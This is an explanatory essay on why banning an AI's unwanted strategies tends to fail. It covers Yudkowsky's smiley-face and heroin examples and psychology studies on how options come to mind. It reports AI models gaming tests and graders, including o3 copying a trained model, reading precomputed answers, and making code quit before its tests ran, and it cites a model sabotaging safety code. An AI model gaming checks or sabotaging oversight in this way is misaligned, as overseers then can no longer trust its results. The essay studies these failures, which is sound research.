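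In the smiles example, suppose the designers forbid faces less than one millimetre across. The AI then makes them one millimetre across. A solid face of that size with the density of water weighs about a milligram, so a million tonnes of matter makes 10^15 faces. Without the ban, the same matter would have made 10^24 faces one micrometre across. The ban cuts the AI's score by a factor of a billion, but 10^15 is still more than 6,000 times the 1.6 × 10^11 smiles that humanity might produce in a day. Raising the minimum to ten centimetres doesn't help either, because a billion tonnes of matter would still make 10^12 faces.

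*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Richard Loosemore, 2014) quotes a 2011 passage in which Yudkowsky made the same point. He wrote that even if designers somehow excluded every tiny smiley and every nanometre-scale doll, the AI would still make as many "smiling human faces" as it could from the available matter.

In his emails, Hibbard suggested a patch of this kind, which was to stop an AI from killing unhappy people by having it count everyone who dies as maximally unhappy. He also suggested averaging people's happiness, so that the AI would gain nothing just by changing the size of the population. If three people's happiness would be 10, 10 and 1, the average would be 7. Killing the third person would no longer raise the average, but preventing that person's birth would raise it to 10.

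Yudkowsky tells a longer story about an AI with the goal of making people happy. It begins by telling jokes and helping landladies take out the rubbish. As it grows more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that, and it turns to cocaine. They ban all known drugs, and it sets out to invent a new one. After further bans, it considers building machines to administer heroin, paying people to do it, and advertising the drug. Once the programmers have blocked all these plans, the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish. When it is too powerful for them to edit, it thinks of a plan they have not blocked, which is to make human brains produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

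Forbidding a policy leads to this only when the AI is searching for whatever achieves its goal, the space of options is too rich for anyone to check every neighbour of the forbidden one, and the designers can't state exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square works because we can see that no other square does quite the same job. Chess is too complicated for us to list every good move, but a chess program doesn't need an endless series of patches, because the rules define exactly what counts as a win.

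A reader's comment on Stuart Armstrong's *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives a real example. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame that required players to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Its designs used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships at the front. The organizers changed the rules so that swapping took longer, but by Lenat's account the changes created more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

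Yudkowsky thought code that made an AI check with its programmers before acting would be an extremely good idea, but he warned that an AI told to maximize the programmers' satisfaction might do so best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why an AI that must check first would rewire anyone's brain before asking. His question is a good one if checking is a condition on every action, but Yudkowsky's warning still applies if the programmers' approval is only one more quantity for the AI to maximize.

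Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a broader objection in a comment on Yudkowsky's account. He agreed that a system built to maximize X minus a list of penalties looked doomed, so he doubted anyone would build one. He expected reasonable people to work on better designs, or at least designs with subtler flaws. He added that when researchers say the problem isn't a real difficulty, they may mean that advanced AI won't pursue explicitly written goals at all.

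Yudkowsky replied that he had trouble finding exactly where they disagreed. He suggested it was over whether advanced AI systems would search for the maximum of anything over a rich set of options. He thought they would. He took Christiano to be relying on "approval agents", which choose the actions they expect a human overseer to approve of, and bet that these would involve such a search once someone worked out the details. He also said he would edit his account to state that the problem depends on this kind of search. Christiano wasn't sure they disagreed at all.

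Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposes treating patches as examples from which an AI could learn a general rule. For example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and the owner adds a new ban each time. The owner could instead have the robot work out what the bans have in common and conclude that it shouldn't break vases. Armstrong hopes that with enough varied patches an AI could infer quite different prohibitions, such as one against imprisoning small children. He leaves open whether this would work, and whether the AI might learn to manipulate people instead.

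A list of patches is a set of labelled examples, so it raises the same problem of choosing among the categories that fit them. One commenter on Armstrong's post is optimistic because neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a separate rule for every colour. Another replies that this helps only when the rule we want is the simplest one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of everything it has seen may be that reward comes from the button.

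## Experiments on people and AI systems, and later uses of the idea

### Which options come to people's minds

Yudkowsky cites no experiments for his explanations. The first two are that people search only for options they like and that they don't look in strange places. Psychologists have studied something close to both, but none of these psychologists tested people who design goals for AI.

Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, had people read short stories about someone with a problem, such as a car that breaks down on the way to the airport, and judge whether various solutions were possible. The solutions were ordinary (taking a taxi), physically impossible (levitating), immoral (hijacking a passing car) or irrational (selling the car in exchange for a ride). Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the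 other half had time to think. According to *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* (Phillips, 2017), the hurried participants called the immoral and irrational solutions impossible almost 40 per cent of the time.

Phillips writes that people with time to think rarely called immoral actions impossible, but the Harvard Gazette (2017) reports that they still called a quarter of them impossible. *The moral landscape of war* (Watkins and Brandt, 2019) found the basic effect again. It was a registered report, a study whose design a journal reviews before the researchers collect their data.

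This fits the first explanation fairly well, since someone who treats a repellent option as impossible has no reason to ask how well it would work. But these participants only judged options the researchers had listed for them, whereas someone proposing a goal for an AI has to think of the options. Some participants in a hurry may also have taken "possible" to mean something like "acceptable".

Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018), in *What Comes to Mind?*, looked at what people come up with themselves. They asked 100 people for the first number that came to mind for quantities such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. Another 100 people estimated either the average or the ideal for the same quantities. For 26 of the 40 quantities, the mean first answer fell between the average and the ideal. These are four of the results:

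| Quantity | Average | Ideal | First to mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of TV a day | 3.38 | 1.63 | 2.87 |
| Sugary drinks a week | 9.17 | 2.41 | 5.91 |
| Percentage of students who cheat on a school exam | 33.00 | 2.17 | 19.50 |
| Drinks a fraternity member has in a weekend | 11.12 | 6.63 | 15.64 |

The last row shows that the answer doesn't always shift toward the ideal. Across all 40 quantities, people's estimates of the average predicted the first answers much more strongly than their ideals did.

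In a second experiment, Bear and colleagues invented a hobby called "flubbing" and showed 400 people how many minutes each of 100 hobbyists had spent on it, with a health grade for each amount. Some participants learned that flubbing was healthy and others that it was dangerous. The researchers then asked them, without warning, for the first number of minutes that came to mind. The mean answer was 60 minutes when flubbing was healthy and 34 when it was dangerous. Participants' estimates of the hobbyists' average time differed much less, at 49 and 41 minutes, so misremembering that average can't explain the whole gap.

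In a follow-up, the researchers gave some participants an irrelevant detail, the altitude at which people flubbed, instead of the health information. These participants' first answers did not differ significantly from their estimates of the average. Goodness in particular therefore seems to affect what comes to mind.

The researchers also compared two ways in which commonness and goodness might combine. If people simply add them, a very common option should come to mind often even if it is terrible. If people multiply them, a very low value for either should usually be enough to keep an option out of mind. The second model fitted the answers much better:

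chance that x comes to mind ∝ Stat(x) × Ideal(x) + C

Here Stat(x) is how common the amount x is, Ideal(x) is how good it is, and C is a small constant that gives every amount some chance of coming to mind. In the fitted model, Ideal(x) was 1 for the healthiest amounts and about 0.05 for the least healthy. Ignoring C, the least healthy amounts were therefore about a twentieth as likely to come to mind as equally common amounts that were the healthiest.

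If the same rule applies to policies, Yudkowsky's first two explanations would reinforce each other. People would sometimes miss heroin as a way to produce smiles because it is bad, and sometimes miss a mirror beside a slow lift because it is unusual. They would almost always miss the tiny molecular faces, which are both bad and unusual. But this extends the result well beyond the experiment, since an unusual number of minutes isn't weird in Yudkowsky's sense, and people who design AI goals have far longer to think than the participants had.

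The wording of the question also matters. Kominsky, Knobe and Bonawitz (2025) ran a similar test on children and adults, using amounts with a true average of 40. Their *Supplementary tables* show that the first amount to come to adults' minds averaged 73 when larger amounts were better and 22 when smaller amounts were better. When the researchers asked for a random sample instead, the averages were 44 and 38. The adults apparently could produce less attractive amounts when asked. This is mildly encouraging for the idea that a better question would help a proposer, although picking a random number is much easier than inventing a strange plan.

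### Thinking on someone else's behalf

Someone who proposes a goal for an AI has to look for options that suit that goal rather than their own preferences. Morris, Phillips and colleagues, in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, tested how well people search when their usual preferences don't fit the situation. In one experiment, 185 people imagined they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, hard to chew or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. Afterwards they listed every food they had thought of and rated each one.

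Of the foods people had thought of, 66 per cent scored above the middle of the scale for how much the person generally liked them, but only 49 per cent scored above it for how well they suited the situation. When people then chose from their own lists, 85 per cent of the final choices scored above the middle for suitability, so they were good at judging the options but worse at thinking of suitable ones.

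A second version is closer to Yudkowsky's problem. People chose a dinner for a friend on crutches who had similar restrictions, knowing that only the friend would eat it. General liking for a food was still more than three times as strong a predictor of whether it came to mind as its suitability for the friend. Yudkowsky suspects that people thinking about an AI fail to adopt its perspective completely, and these participants may have done something similar with the friend. In a third experiment, liking predicted what came to mind much better than how often people ate a food, which suggests that they weren't simply thinking of the foods they ate most often.

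Another experiment counts against the simplest form of Yudkowsky's explanation. People first learned how many points each month of the year was worth, then had to name a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet. The points were now irrelevant, but months worth more points still came to mind more often. The lowest-scoring months also came to mind somewhat more often than they would if people simply favored good options. Evidently an option can come to mind because it is terrible, which might be why heroin or an AI that kills everyone occurs to some people.

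Morris and colleagues argue that it is usually efficient to think first of options that have worked well before. In their simulation, an agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Evaluating an action takes one unit and carrying one out takes 25, so the agent can evaluate everything and perform the best action once, or evaluate nothing and perform 41 mediocre ones. The agent did best by considering between 2 and 12 actions, except when an action's past value perfectly predicted its present value. It is therefore sensible for a person to consider a handful of familiar options, though they will sometimes miss the best one in an unusual situation. By the same arithmetic, an AI that could evaluate actions almost instantly would do better with a much wider search.

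### Shortcuts that AI systems find

Researchers have many examples of AI systems earning high scores in ways their designers didn't intend, a problem known as reward hacking. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described several in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to speed up a script for fine-tuning a language model, or training it further for some purpose, without changing what the script did. o3 skipped the training and copied a model that had already been fine-tuned. In another task, o3 was supposed to write a fast program for a graphics chip, but it found and returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed.

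METR found this kind of cheating in about 30 per cent of o3's runs on one set of research tasks, but in less than 1 per cent of its runs on a broader set of software tasks. One likely reason is that o3 could see the scoring code in the first set, so it had more ways to cheat.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what happens when training rewards such tricks. They asked a model to write programs that passed a set of tests, but the model could instead make a program quit with a success signal before the tests ran. When the prompt said such tricks were acceptable, the model ended up using them more than 99 per cent of the time. When the prompt didn't say so, learning the tricks also made the model behave worse in other situations. In one evaluation, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12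 per cent of the time.

These studies support the part of Yudkowsky's argument about AI, that a system searching for a high score can settle on something its designers didn't want, even when a good solution is available. They provide much less evidence about why a designer might miss such an option. MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately chose coding problems they knew the model could cheat on, and gave it documents describing how. METR's staff may not have thought of copying the trained model, or they may have thought of it and not expected o3 to try. To find out, researchers could ask the designers of a task to list every way of cheating they can think of, then compare the lists with what the AI does.

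Most of these tricks aren't especially weird either. Students copy answers, and a person who can't win a game may refuse to finish it. An older AI program similarly paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. None of these tricks breaks a broad generalization about how the world works, so the studies are poor evidence that people overlook an option because it is weird.

### Language models that can tell good outcomes from bad

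Hardly anyone outside Arbital seems to have cited "Missing the weird alternative" by name. Arbital's page on the unforeseen maximum cites it and adds that if people hadn't already failed to imagine such options, we would worry less that an AI's good behavior during development might mislead them. This argument relies heavily on the historical cases, which are few and disputed. Later writers have mostly argued about the underlying problem of whether an AI's goal will leave out something we value.

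In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 had made part of the problem look easier than Yudkowsky and others at MIRI had expected. They had warned that it would be hard to construct a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones, because human values are complex. Barnett replied that we can now describe an outcome to GPT-4 and ask whether it is good. He said the answers were approaching the quality of an average person's, and he saw no reason to demand much more. He thought they could serve as an adequate "human value function".

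If Barnett is right, a language model could catch the mistake when a proposer forgets that people don't want tiny molecular faces. It could identify the faces as a disaster or supply the values missing from U.

Defenders of MIRI answered that the worry had always been whether an AI would care about what people value, not whether it would understand it. Barnett agreed that these are different and said he wasn't claiming that GPT-4 cared. But he asked why MIRI had put so much emphasis on the complexity of human values if it had always expected AI to understand them. Yudkowsky's own words partly support Barnett. In *Magical Categories* he had written that the real problem was "one of communication", meaning that no training data could fully convey to an AI the boundaries of a category such as "good".

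One defender of Yudkowsky read that passage as a claim about timing. An AI has to understand what we mean by "good" while we can still change its goals, but it may become too powerful to change before it understands well enough. On this reading, sensible moral advice from a model today is encouraging but not conclusive, because the model may not yet understand what people would want after long reflection.

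Other critics doubted that GPT-4's judgment would be reliable in situations far from ordinary life, for example if an AI had to design a utopia. Barnett pointed out that few if any people could design one either. He thought an AI that followed common-sense morality would avoid drastic, irreversible actions and would work out with us what sort of future to build.

A harder objection is that a smarter AI might search for whatever the language model rates highest, and find some rare kind of nonsense. As with the programmers' approval, Barnett's proposal is much safer if an AI consults the model before acting than if it maximizes the model's ratings.

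METR's results show that an AI can correctly answer questions about a user's intentions and still not act on them. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the kind of cheating it had used fitted the user's intentions, it answered no every time. This doesn't refute Barnett, whose claim was only about knowledge.

### Goals written in code

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that language models have misled people about future AI. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he recalls that researchers often discussed AI systems that follow a goal literally, like the genie in a story. Many of them now regard that worry as almost a joke, because a language model asked to help make paperclips will help in a normal, human way. Byrnes agrees that current models generally behave this way, but he expects the old failures to return.

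He argues that language models behave in human ways because they learn mostly by imitation. They first learn to predict human text, then write what they would predict. To show how much this matters, he guesses a model's chance of writing a correct proof for a difficult mathematics problem. It might be 10^-50 before any training, 0.1 per cent after learning from text, 1 per cent after training on ratings of its answers, and 30 per cent after training on problems with checkable answers. With these made-up figures, learning from text multiplies the chance by 10^47, and the later training multiplies it by only 300.

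Byrnes expects a different kind of AI, one that learns the way brains do, to replace language models. It would not start by imitating people. Its desires would come from a reward function, code that sets how much reward the AI gets for what happens. If the code adds a point whenever a camera detects a smile, the AI will tend to want whatever earns points, even if the programmer wanted people to be happy. Watching people would give it useful information about them but would not make it want to act as they do. The AI might also learn desires that differ from its reward function, though Byrnes generally expects this to make things worse.

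In an imagined conversation, someone asks why the programmers can't train a system to recognize good and bad behavior and use its ratings as the reward. Byrnes replies that an AI searching hard enough will find strange things that the system rates too highly. This already happens with language models, which may print something like the word "bean" over and over if developers push them too hard toward high ratings. Such output is much more like the tiny faces than a copied answer is, because it is bizarre and nobody wants it.

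The other speaker replies that a model printing "bean" is harmless, since it has become less capable. Byrnes agrees about current models, but thinks this is because their abilities come mainly from imitation. He expects future AI to get its abilities from pursuing reward, in which case a badly chosen reward could produce a competent agent with a strange goal.

Byrnes is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. He thinks programmers will be able to choose an AI's basic drives directly. He suspects that the human genome builds compassion into the brain's reward function with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code, but he says nobody yet knows what those lines should be. His argument depends heavily on his forecast that a new kind of AI will replace language models. If developers keep training AI mainly by imitation, they may avoid much of the problem he describes.

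Even so, he thinks language models are becoming less safe as developers train them more on tasks with checkable answers. That training rewards success however the model achieves it. He cites reports from heavy users that newer models lie and cheat more than earlier ones.

Paul Christiano, who had earlier expected developers to build something better than a written goal with a list of penalties, has a similar worry. *'Sock puppets'* (*Forbes Australia*, November 2026) reported that he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He was concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Designers who had thought of every weird alternative could still face this problem, because they may know that a model can game its grading but have no better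 way to grade it.
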